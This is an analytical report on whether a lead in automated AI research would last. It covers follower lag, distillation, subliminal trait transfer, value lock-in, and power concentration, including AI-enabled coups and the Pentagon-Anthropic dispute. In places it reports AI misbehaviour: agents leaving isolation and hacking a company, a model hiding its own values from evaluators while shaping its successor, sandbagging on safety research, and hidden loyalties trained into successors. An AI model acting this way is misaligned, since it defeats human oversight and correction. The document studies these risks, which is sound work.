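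The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a longer lag when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. It used nine benchmarks in five fields and estimated each model's ability from its results on tasks of varying difficulty. CAISI put DeepSeek's model about eight months behind the American frontier, whereas DeepSeek's own figures implied two months. On a well-known public coding benchmark, DeepSeek's model scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On a coding test that CAISI had kept private, they scored 44% and 78%. DeepSeek may have trained on material close to the public tests, or reported the benchmarks that suited its model. CAISI says it chose its own benchmarks before seeing the results.

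AISI measured only hacking skills. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model four months older on short tasks and one almost seven months older on simulated attacks on whole networks. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* adds two more recent results.

| Measured by | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open and closed models, many benchmarks | 3 months |
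| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The same | 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, five fields | 8 months |
| AISI, for most of 2025 | Open and closed models, hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | The same | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open and closed models, reasoning about furniture assembly | 7 months |

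Followers seem to be about four to eight months behind, and further behind on tests they could not prepare for. The lag has no clear trend, since it grew by a month on one index but shrank on AISI's hacking tasks. In October 2026, Franzen reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the index that yaroslavvb used, and that Moonshot planned to publish the weights on 4 November. But high scores do not always make a model useful. Cloutier and colleagues say that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, despite the excitement when it came out.

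All these figures compare released models. If a leader uses a new model internally for two months before releasing it, a follower who is four months behind on released models could be six months behind in research. Followers have unreleased models too, which would offset some of the extra two months.

Research at the leading American developers appears to have sped up over this period, yet followers' lag in months did not clearly grow. Followers therefore probably sped up too, by copying, using AI themselves, or both.

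### What automation would change

Whether copying could keep up with automated research depends on two quantities. Let s be the follower's research speed as a share of the leader's, and let c be the work it takes to copy an advance as a share of the work it took to make it. The follower copies advances faster than the leader makes them if

s > c.

If the follower works 40% as fast as the leader and copying takes a fifth of the original effort, the follower copies two advances for every new one the leader makes and soon has nothing left to copy. But if AI has made the leader's research 100 times as fast as human research and the follower's only twice as fast, the follower works 2% as fast as the leader. To catch up, it must be able to copy advances with less than 2% of the original effort.

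There are good reasons to expect s to fall and c to rise. If progress accelerates sharply, a follower six months behind might still depend mostly on human researchers when the leader no longer does. With AI doing the research, few people would know the important secrets, so a follower would learn much less from a spy or a new hire. The leader could also keep its best models to itself. IFP warns that faster automation could widen the gap between the models a company uses internally and those the public can use.

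The leader's computer security might also improve, because AI that is good at breaking into systems can find the holes in its owner's defences. Followers' models are well behind at hacking. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a July 2026 test of hacking ability, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. CAISI based its estimate for K3 on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so the exact gap is uncertain.

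Followers get automated researchers too, and some already get them from the leaders. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude to help develop its training environments and research new model designs, and SenseTime used it to launch and monitor training runs. This raises s. Better AI can also lower c, because a follower that can study a product, or even just a demonstration, has fewer possibilities to search than the inventor had.

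AI systems that do research may not keep secrets as well as one might expect, either. Chan and colleagues describe about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation but coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and hacked another company. Agents that can do this could also leak information.

Automation would probably stop followers from learning secrets through the leaders' staff, but help them rediscover those secrets faster. Its effect on distillation depends on what the leaders choose to sell. Zhipu's switch to another company's model suggests that one developer cannot prevent distillation while a close rival keeps selling. A developer several months ahead of everyone could do so alone, but two developers that were level would both have to stop selling, either by agreement or by government order. Such a decision could be part of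 a critical juncture, unlike a slow loss of secrecy.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about much of this in 2008 in posts on their shared blog, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky expected that a single project could find a few deep insights, build an AI that improved itself, and leave everyone else behind before they could react. He thought progress was local, happening mostly inside one system.

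Hanson thought that progress comes mainly from many small improvements spread across the whole economy. No group makes more than a few of them, so a group that wants to grow fast has to trade with others and learn from them. One of his examples was Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory invented the computer mouse in the 1960s. Engelbart wanted to build tools to make his team better at building tools. The tools were excellent, but other people adopted them, and the laboratory never grew faster than other groups.

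Hanson also listed what affects how far the leader in a race gets ahead of the rest. The lead is larger when a design works only once all its parts are right, and smaller when there are leaks and shared standards. All known life on Earth descends from one winner, but when people invented farming and industry, their neighbours could copy them. Hanson expected AI to be more like farming and industry, and he thought projects that shared parts and knowledge would beat those that made everything themselves.

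Yudkowsky replied that it would be hard for AI systems with different designs to exchange what they had learned. He pointed out that nobody could buy a standard package of knowledge and plug it into a new AI. Distillation now comes close to such an exchange, because one model can learn from another's answers even if their designs differ. Hanson expected sharing to keep competitors close, and that has held up well so far. He also expected the sharers to win, which has held up less well, since the strongest models have mostly come from companies that use public research and keep their own methods private.

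Automated research would also weaken Hanson's assumption that groups need outsiders because they cannot make most improvements themselves. A developer with millions of capable AI researchers might make most of them itself, though it would still need chips, power and factories from other people. So Hanson's argument applies better to a leader trying to outgrow the rest of the world than to one improving its software for a few months.

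### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason to doubt that a short lead would matter. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate inventing AI methods from developing useful products and from adopting those products. They expect adoption to take decades because people, companies and laws have to change first. They use "diffusion" to mean the spread of AI use through an economy, not the spread of knowledge to rivals.

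Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is electricity. Factory owners gained little from just replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. They had to redesign their buildings, their production lines and the way people worked, which took about forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but only for 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

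If a leader needs ten years to turn better AI into a stronger economy or army, a follower eight months behind will have equally good AI long before then. The follower might even benefit first. Chan, a China analyst who testified to a House committee in April 2026, says that Chinese policymakers aim to spread AI through manufacturing, health care and other sectors and do not have AGI as their goal. (This is Kyle Chan, not the Chan who led the work on intelligence explosions.)

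However, some uses of AI do not depend on adoption across the economy. AI developers have changed how they work within months, and a government could run a hacking campaign from a few data centers. A leading country could try to disable its rivals' weapons or research without waiting for hospitals and factories to reorganise. So although slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that a country would quickly outgrow the rest of the world, it is a much weaker reason to doubt that the country could use a short lead to attack.

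### The atomic monopoly

The American monopoly on nuclear weapons shows how several of these channels worked when the leader tried hard to keep a secret. It lasted 49 months, from the first American test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. The Soviet bomb was essentially a copy of the American one, whose design Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project, had given to the Soviets.

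The historian David Holloway estimates in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any help from spies. Espionage therefore shortened the American monopoly by roughly two years, when it might have lasted six or seven. The United States also published the Smyth Report, a general account of how its bomb project had worked, within days of bombing Hiroshima, and a Soviet publisher printed 30,000 copies of a translation.

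Copying the design did not make the rest of the work much faster. The first Soviet reactor started up in December 1946, four years after the first American one, and each country then took about 32 months to test a bomb. The Soviet project had to find uranium and build an industry to turn it into plutonium, and the stolen design was little help with either. A follower that has the leader's model but lacks chips is in a similar position, and American export controls are meant to keep China there.

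American leaders rejected a preventive war partly for moral and political reasons, but they also lacked the means to be sure of winning. According to declassified figures, the United States had 9 bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. In May 1949 a committee of American officers led by General Hubert Harmon examined a plan to attack 70 Soviet cities. The committee expected the attack to kill up to 2.7 million people and destroy 30% to 40% of Soviet industry, but not to make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing into Western Europe. Occupying and governing the country would have taken millions of soldiers.

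The United States also misjudged its own lead. In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb in mid-1953, but it tested its first one less than two months later. Anyone who wanted to use the American monopoly before it ended would have thought they had years to do so.

A lead in AI should be shorter than the lead in atomic bombs was. AI developers sell the public access to their models, which nobody did with bombs. A thief can copy weights in hours, whereas plutonium has to be made in a reactor. Today's followers are also months behind rather than four years, and the larger ones already have chips and data centers.

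Other differences from the atomic bomb make a short lead in AI more dangerous. AI can speed up work on its successor, which an atomic bomb could not do. A few crude bombs were enough for the Soviet Union to threaten an attacker with heavy losses, even when the United States had many more. A follower with a few copies of an older AI model might have no comparable way to deter the leader, though a follower that already has nuclear weapons could still do so unless AI helped the leader disable them. Advanced AI, with enough robots, could also do some of the policing and administration for which the United States would have needed an occupying army.

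## Whether the values of the first automated researchers would last

Distillation can spread a leading developer's values even as it shortens that developer's lead. Whether those values last depends on which ones are meant. The developer writes down the values it wants its models to have, the models acquire values in training that may differ from the written ones, and the people in charge have their own. Any of these could change without the others changing.

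*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document. It was written for the models Anthropic offers to the general public, and it says that some specialised models don't fully fit it. A model that did research only inside the company might therefore follow a different text, one that outsiders had never read.

### How a model could shape its successor

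Once AI does the research, it could influence the next model by writing training data, grading answers, choosing experiments or drafting the specification. Claude already does some of this. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, Claude writes conversations and responses that fit the constitution and ranks possible answers, and Anthropic can train future versions on the results. Anthropic also lists "several Claude models" among the constitution's authors.

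A model that chose the experiments could try to preserve its own values. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) includes a test question in which the model must choose between making its successor follow the official specification, which might mean giving up its own preferences, and making the successor share its own values while hiding this from evaluators.

Values could also pass on without such a plan. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a language model as learning to play many characters from its training text, before later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. If this is right, according to Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, training a model on an older model's answers teaches it to be the kind of character that would give those answers. The older model's values may therefore carry over even though developers mostly choose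 such data because the answers are correct. Forethought cites experiments in which a student model picked up its teacher's intentions even after researchers had removed every case of the teacher acting on them.

If AI drafts the specification, the choice of model may matter. In *Can AI agents make law?* (2026), models from several developers drafted clauses for a constitution. Red lines and harm took up 20% of the clauses from DeepSeek's and Google's models, but only about 8% of those from Mistral's and Z.ai's. Some clauses prohibited the coercive reprogramming of AI systems, a rule that would make a developer's next model harder to correct if the developer adopted it. But a model might write something quite different if asked to draft its own developer's specification.

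A model's values can also affect the research it does. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models did worse work on some safety research, and that this was associated with the model's ethical doubts. A developer that wants the work done has a reason to train such doubts out of the next model, whatever its specification says about ethics.

### Traits hidden in numbers

The best-known evidence that models can pass on traits unnoticed comes from Cloud and colleagues, who described what they called subliminal learning in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) explain the method in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and train a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often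 names cats, although its training data never mentioned them.

Cloud's team found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but only for some animals in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), the effect also required the teacher and student to share an underlying model or behave very similarly. A shared starting point matters because the same internal changes then have similar effects in both models, so a student that learns to imitate the teacher's numbers also tends to become more like the teacher in other ways.

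Later researchers disagree about how robust this effect is. Nief and colleagues trained students with LoRA, a method that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. In one case, a Qwen model's rate of mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%. But the rate was only 12.9% when they removed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model had received during training. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, as developers do in their main training runs.

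In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did find transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model with 160 million parameters. They also found much weaker transfer between models that differed in their starting weights, training data, size or design. The table shows how often a student favoured the teacher's animal more than every control student did, and by how much in those cases. The control students had trained on numbers from a model without the preference.

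| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median rise in the chance of naming the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different design | 14% | 2.5 points |

So a new model trained from scratch would probably inherit little this way, but an updated version of the same model could inherit much more. During an intelligence explosion, developers might prefer to keep updating one model because avoiding long training runs would speed up progress, but this would also make hidden traits more likely to persist.

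Scrambling the data does not reliably prevent the transfer. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites experiments in which shuffling the numbers or rewording the text destroyed the signal. Tang and colleagues instead replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that kept only the frequency of each number. Between 40% and 92% of the transfer survived in one family of models, and between 5% and 36% in another.

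A developer that knows which trait to look for has a better option. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces the transfer to a single direction in the teacher's internal activity, and removing that direction's influence from the training data prevented the student from learning the trait. But *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student may become more likely to show a related trait instead of the teacher's, so a test for the teacher's trait could miss the change.

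A model that only grades another model's answers can still pass on a preference. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had student models write invented syllables or numbers, which a judge model with a favourite animal then scored. They tried 48 combinations of student, judge, type of text and pair of animals, and found clear transfer in 17. The effects were small, and they say a typical one would change the relative odds of two animals' names by about 7%. They detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family, so a developer could reduce the risk by grading with an unrelated model.

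### After many generations

One round of training is weak evidence of whether a value would last through the dozens of models that automated researchers might build. Vo and colleagues ran the experiment for ten generations, starting with a model that mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal. Each generation was a fresh copy of Qwen trained only on numbers its predecessor had generated. The share of answers mentioning owls fell to 55.6% in the first generation and 21.1% in the tenth. The original Qwen never mentioned them in 300 answers.

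After the first generation, the rate fell by an average of about a tenth with each generation. If that continued, it would be about 2% by the thirtieth. But the decline seemed to be slowing, and ten generations are too few to tell whether the rate would level off above zero. The researchers also chose two of the three chains because the teachers in them produced plenty of usable data, so a typical chain might do worse.

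The preference could also be present without showing in the model's answers. When the researchers removed the standard system prompt, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but its internal activity still differed from the original model's in the same direction as the teacher's. A developer relying on ordinary tests could therefore conclude that a trait was gone when it had only stopped appearing in some settings. The researchers could detect the hidden preference because they had the original teachers for comparison.

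In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) studied traits openly visible in the training text, including flattery, hostility to humans and a mystical tone they called "bliss". When each model started from the same original, the traits mostly faded or held steady. With enough data, bliss lasted at least 20 rounds. A trait grew markedly stronger in only 12 of the 270 trials that used documents as training data.

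The traits grew reliably under a different procedure, in which the researchers started each model from its predecessor's weights and trained it to prefer the predecessor's answers to the original model's. A developer could prevent the growth by restarting from the original model each time, but that would take longer, and a developer racing competitors might not want to wait.

All these models are small by current standards, and a liking for owls is very different from a view about who should hold power. Developers also deliberately train their models to have the values they want, and this training could override values inherited by accident. Forethought expects specific, easily noticed behaviours to be easy to correct, and broad attitudes or goals to be harder. The experiments make accidental inheritance plausible, but they give little reason to expect precise values to survive a long series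 of redesigns unless somebody works to preserve them.

### What would stop a developer from revising them

A developer can rewrite its specification at any time, and Anthropic has already done so. *Living constitutions* (2026) describes Anthropic's 2023 constitution as a set of short rules drawn from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. The January 2026 version is a 79-page explanation of broad values, according to *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026). Askell and colleagues expect the document to change in important ways again.

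Several things still make a specification hard to change. Forethought points out that a company has to get its lawyers, engineers and executives to agree again, and may have built its training methods around the old text. The company has learned from billions of conversations where the current behaviour goes wrong, but a new version could fail in ways nobody has seen. Customers also get used to a model, which made it hard for OpenAI to retire GPT-4o.

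These obstacles could matter most during an intelligence explosion. Forethought imagines AI doubling in intelligence every week for two or three months. The people in charge would have many urgent decisions to make, so they might just train each model towards the previous one's specification. They could ask AI to help rewrite the specification, but if they suspected that the AI was misaligned, this would be one of the last jobs they should give it. OpenAI writes its specification to apply up to three months ahead, and during an intelligence explosion those months could bring as much progress as years at today's pace.

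A developer could write alternative specifications in advance, along with the training data and tests for them. But it cannot erase the old text. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz observes that the constitution and people's discussions of it will be in the data that future models learn from, including other companies' models. He suggests that Anthropic promise to consult both Askell and the latest Claude before any change, and to say publicly if it overrides either of them. That would slow a reckless revision, but it would also give each model a say over its successor.

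The values a model has acquired are harder to revise, because the developer must first notice what is wrong with them. A developer that relies on AI to write the tests and interpret the results could miss a trait that all its models share. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) says that when a revised system starts choosing its successors, any guarantees about the old system need checking again. Nobody knows how reliable such checks would be over a long series of updates.

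Askell and colleagues ask Claude to prioritize not undermining human oversight above its other ethical principles for now, because training might leave a model with harmful values that people need to correct before they spread. If Claude acquired this priority and passed it on, its successors would be easier to change, so their other values would be less likely to become locked in. Whoever corrected them would also have more influence over the outcome.

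A developer cannot retrain its leaders as it can a model, but under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should refuse to help them concentrate power illegitimately. This would restrain them only if the model had really acquired that value and they could not train another model without it.

Longer lives would do little to keep most rulers in power, but could do a lot to help a regime keep its ideology if it already had everything else under control. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, cites an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. It also cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China.

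### Preserving, pursuing and defending values

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman ask whether someone determined to make values last could succeed. They claim that, with AGI, people could preserve a detailed record of their values, build institutions that competently pursue those values, and protect those institutions from disruption for millions of years.

They are confident that these values could be preserved. A written rule cannot answer questions its writers never considered, but an institution could store an entire AI system that had spent a long time learning what those writers meant. Computers can detect and correct copying errors, and with copies in many places, only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

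But a perfect copy also preserves mistakes. Askell and colleagues say their document is probably unclear or even contradictory in places. An institution that stored Claude to interpret the document would preserve the values Claude had acquired, including any that Anthropic never intended and had not yet found.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are less certain that an AI would keep pursuing the stored values. If its goals were cleanly separate from the rest of its thinking, it could learn new things without its goals changing. But human values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, and new experiences sometimes change them. The values of AI trained on examples may be similar.

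Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest several ways to limit drift in an AI's values. An institution could frequently reset its AI to an earlier state, run an unused copy of the original to make important decisions, and have some systems supervise others. It could also let many copies vote. If each of 11 copies had an independent 10% chance of drifting, a majority would drift in only about one vote in 3,400.

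Voting works much less well if all the copies drift for the same reason, such as a persuasive new argument. Resetting a copy has a similar problem, because the copy must learn how the world has changed before it can judge it, and what it learns might change its values. The institution could explain the situation to several copies in different ways and investigate if they disagreed. As a last resort, it could ban certain philosophical questions or stop technological progress altogether. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate drift, though they cannot rule out every source of it.

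These methods suit an institution that has finished developing its AI much better than one in the middle of an intelligence explosion. A developer cannot reset its automated researchers to last year's version and also benefit from this year's improvements. Each new model might also differ in ways that older supervisors do not understand. The values of the first automated researchers would therefore have to survive the fastest period of change before anyone could use the best methods for preserving them.

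The claim about disruption depends on the large assumption that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance, or that most of the world's powers have set it up together. It could then use AI in place of soldiers and officials who might rebel, and even assign an AI to watch each person. In 2022, chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent, so watching one person all year would have cost about $88,000. But the price of computing has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. An institution with such dominance might therefore be able to afford to keep it, but how likely anyone is to achieve it is a separate question.

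An institution with a constant annual risk of failure would need that risk to be below about one in 1.4 million to have an even chance of lasting a million years.

### Rulers and competition

Robin Hanson doubts that AI would make values stable just by being immortal. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his 2022 response to MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, he points out that firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely while their values change greatly. Software can be copied perfectly, yet people keep changing it, and it stops working well if they don't.

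Hanson argues that MacAskill mixes up two ways values might stop changing. A ruler with stable values could take over the world and forbid all other values. Or many groups could keep competing in a stable environment until the values that helped them compete had become the most common. Only a ruler could reliably preserve the values of the first automated researchers, since competition would preserve them only if they happened to help groups compete. Hanson thinks a takeover would require the kind of sudden, local leap in AI that he has long doubted.

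In *The importance of AI character*, MacAskill and Davidson (2026) accept that competition will considerably narrow the range of characters that AI systems can have. But they think it leaves room for choice, since Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok already differ and all have customers. Competition also does little to test how AI systems behave in rare situations. If a general told an AI to build a regiment loyal only to him, its response could decide whether a coup succeeded, but how it might respond would hardly affect its developer's sales beforehand. During an intelligence explosion, there may be only one leading company, and too little time for it to lose business over its mistakes.

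Hanson also worries that attempts to prevent lock-in could cause it. MacAskill would like humanity to reflect on its values for a long time before doing anything irreversible, which might require some authority to limit competition in the meantime. Hanson thinks an authority strong enough to do this could freeze values sooner than competition would.

Holden Karnofsky has criticised his own case for lock-in, which he made in a series of essays on why this could be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky calls his discussion of the subject "pretty hand-wavy". He thinks that advanced technology could remove many causes of change, such as ageing, natural disasters and governments' limited control over their people. But it would not obviously stop societies from attacking one another. That threat might end if one power got far enough ahead,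 if the major powers agreed to divide up space, or if defence became much easier than attack. Karnofsky is far from confident about any of this. (Anthropic now lists him among the contributors to Claude's constitution.)

Karnofsky also makes a more general argument for lock-in. A society open to change can always decide to lock something in later, but once it has, it may never get out. If such a society had a 1% chance of locking something in each century, it would have about a 63% chance of doing so within 10,000 years. However, this argument only supports lock-in happening eventually, which might be thousands of years after the society abandoned the values of the first automated researchers.

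### Lock-in escape velocity

MacAskill answers the objection that nobody can yet build an institution to last a million years. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, he imagines a world government whose leaders can ensure only that they stay in power for the next 10 years. They use that time to secure another 20 years, then those 20 to secure another 40, and so on. He calls this lock-in escape velocity. The point of no return could therefore come before anyone had the technology for permanent control.

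If each period is twice as long as the last, it takes only 17 periods to exceed a million years. The table shows the leaders' chance of lasting that long.

| Chance of losing power in each period | Chance of lasting 17 periods (1.3 million years) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 84% |
| 5% | 42% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 20% | 2% |

These odds are far better than those of a regime that has to renew its power every 10 years, which would need to succeed more than 100,000 times. But the leaders' chance of losing power in each period must stay low even as the periods get longer. A 5% risk over the first 10 years is about 0.5% a year, but over the last period, which lasts 655,360 years, it is less than one in 10 million a year.

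Escape velocity also applies better to power than to particular values. MacAskill notes that a group might at first only keep itself in power, and lock in specific laws later. Before then, its members could change their minds many times and replace their AI systems' values each time. A rule they gave their AI in 2028 would last only if they kept wanting it or gave the AI enough power early on to stop them from removing it.

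### Several developers, several specifications

If several developers automated their research within a few months of one another, no single set of values would dominate at first. Their specifications might then become more alike. Anthropic has released its constitution for anyone to use without permission, and MacAskill and Davidson expect the few leading companies to copy what seems to work for the others. Distillation could also spread the character that shows in a model's answers from one company's models to another's. Hidden traits would probably spread much less, because the companies' models have different starting weights and designs.

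Governments will also make demands about AI's values. MacAskill and Davidson expect that the US government would not accept an AI that might ever try to overthrow it, and that the Chinese government would object to foreign armies using AI that would help to overthrow the Chinese Communist Party. A Chinese developer could train its model on Claude's answers to give it the manner and much of the everyday ethics of Claude, then train it separately on anything that mattered to the party.

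Rivals could also agree on a few rules for their AI systems without agreeing on the rest of their specifications. MacAskill describes treaties that AI systems would enforce in both countries. Each side would need to verify that all of the other's military and police AI followed the treaty, which would require a much better understanding of how these systems work internally than anyone has now. If that became possible, two governments that agreed on little else could make a ban on overthrowing each other last indefinitely, while their companies kept rewriting the rest of the specifications.

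## Who controls the leading developer, and whether that would be fixed

Any rule about what AI systems may do depends on who controls the companies that train them. At present, no chief executive runs a frontier developer alone. A new model needs researchers to design it, engineers to keep the training run going, and security and legal staff willing to approve it. Once AI does most of that work, the person instructing the AI needs far fewer people to agree.

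### Refusing, leaking and leaving

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days. The board had the legal power to remove him, but the company was worth little without its staff. If AI had been doing the research, the board could have let them leave. A future chief executive whose company had automated its research could likewise ignore a staff revolt.

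Staff still have some of this influence. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support work on ways to pace automated AI research, according to IFP. When Anthropic sued the Pentagon in March, employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

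Someone who wants to misuse a model in secret also needs everyone who knows about the misuse to keep quiet. Suppose each of them has an independent 1% chance of reporting it.

| People who know | Chance that nobody reports it |
|---|---|
| 5 | 95% |
| 50 | 61% |
| 200 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% |

Real people influence one another, so one leak may encourage more, and a threat may silence a whole team. Even so, a plan that would have no hope of staying secret in a company of thousands could be fairly safe from leaks among five people.

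A company could end up with so few people even if it doesn't want secrecy, because AI is cheaper than expert staff and people may slow it down. For a while, though, companies might hire more researchers, because each one gets more done with AI. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, points out in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* that if chips stay scarce, companies will still decide through internal politics which research gets them. He thinks those politics are much harder to automate than coding. The people who take part in those decisions would probably keep their influence longest.

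Automation could also make wrongdoing easier to trace. Chan, Padarath and colleagues note that AI systems leave detailed logs of their work, and that a company can monitor these systems continuously, which human employees would not accept. But if the chief executive controls both the logs and the AI that checks them, other people may not find out about a problem.

### AI-enabled coups

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar apply this reasoning to whole countries in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Seizing power has always required the cooperation of soldiers, officials and others, and some attempts failed because these people refused. AI could remove that obstacle in several ways. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the head of state. Someone could train a hidden loyalty into a model that armies and ministries then adopt. Or a small group could keep for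 itself a model far better than anyone else's at hacking, planning or designing weapons.

Automated research would make a hidden loyalty much easier to insert. Today, anyone inserting one would have to get it past the colleagues who choose the data, run the training and test the result. If AI did all three jobs on one person's instructions, no colleague would need to know. The AI could then train the same loyalty into its successors. The preference for owls faded over ten generations, but nobody was trying to preserve it. Someone who wanted to keep a loyalty could test each new model for it and repeat the training whenever it weakened.

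Because a company has no army, its leaders could use secretly loyal AI to seize a country only after the armed forces had come to depend on the company's models, or after its AI had found some other source of force. Armies buy and test equipment slowly, and a government could use models from several developers so that no single company's hidden loyalties would decide the outcome. A head of state who already commands the armed forces would have far fewer steps to take.

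Chan and colleagues claim more broadly that existing checks work only while no actor can "vastly out-think and out-execute the others". They mention people with privileged access to the best systems could target key decision-makers with persuasion. They expect that automating important state functions would reduce the number of people whose support a ruler needs.

But concentrated power can be insecure. If a government had seized OpenAI in 2023, it could not have made the researchers do good work. An automated developer consists mostly of weights, chips and passwords, and its AI might work just as well for a new owner. A government, a rival executive or an AI system that had stopped obeying people could therefore take control more easily, and would have fewer people to threaten or bribe. Automation could make it more likely that a few people control the leading developer, but less certain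 that the same few would still control it ten years later.

### What states still have

Governments can stop a data center without understanding the AI inside it, and the AI's intelligence would not by itself prevent this. They can cut off its electricity, send the police, or order the owner of the chips to shut them down. Because OpenAI and Anthropic rent their chips, officials might not need either company's cooperation.

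However, it could affect whether anyone gave the order. A developer might persuade officials not to give it, conceal what it was doing, or become so important to the economy or the armed forces that shutting it down would do too much harm. Chan and colleagues want governments to agree on procedures with data center operators in advance, including ways to pause particular research workloads.

Courts and legislatures have a different problem in that they move slowly. The examples in the table come from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and a bill before Congress. The table shows how much progress at today's pace would fit into each period if AI research ran ten times as fast.

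| Step | Time | Progress at today's pace |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic | 3 days | 1 month |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident, under the proposed FRONTIER Act | 3 days | 1 month |
| Anthropic's lawsuit in California, from filing to ruling | 171 days | 4.7 years |
| Longest time allowed for removing Claude from Pentagon systems | 180 days | 4.9 years |
| Anthropic's case in the Washington appeals court, from filing to ruling | 200 days | 5.5 years |

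The appeals court had already agreed to expedite the case. Acceleration therefore weakens judges and legislators much more than it weakens a president or minister who can act within days. Even if a government kept control of a developer, fewer people within it might share that control.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The clearest test so far of a government's power over a leading developer was a contract dispute. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) recounts that Anthropic agreed to drop most limits on the military's use of Claude, but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it did not, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production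 Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with it.

The California court ruled on 27 August that these measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. A week later, a Pentagon official insisted that the label still applied, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation that the Pentagon had made under another law. The majority found "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in the Pentagon's information systems posed a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*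 (2026).

Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. But the panel's decision conflicts less with the California court's than it seems to, because the two concern different laws and the California court also accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own AI supplier.

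The government was using its power as a customer. It did not order Anthropic to slow its research, change how it trained its models or hand over their weights. The contract was worth up to $200 million over two years, so losing it would cost Anthropic about 0.15% of its annualised revenue.

The ban on contractors could have done far more damage. Google and SpaceX rent chips to Anthropic and also sell to the Pentagon. If the ban had forced them to choose between these customers, Anthropic could have lost much of the computing power it needs for research. The California court found that Hegseth had no authority to impose the ban, which was the one measure that might have affected automated research. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

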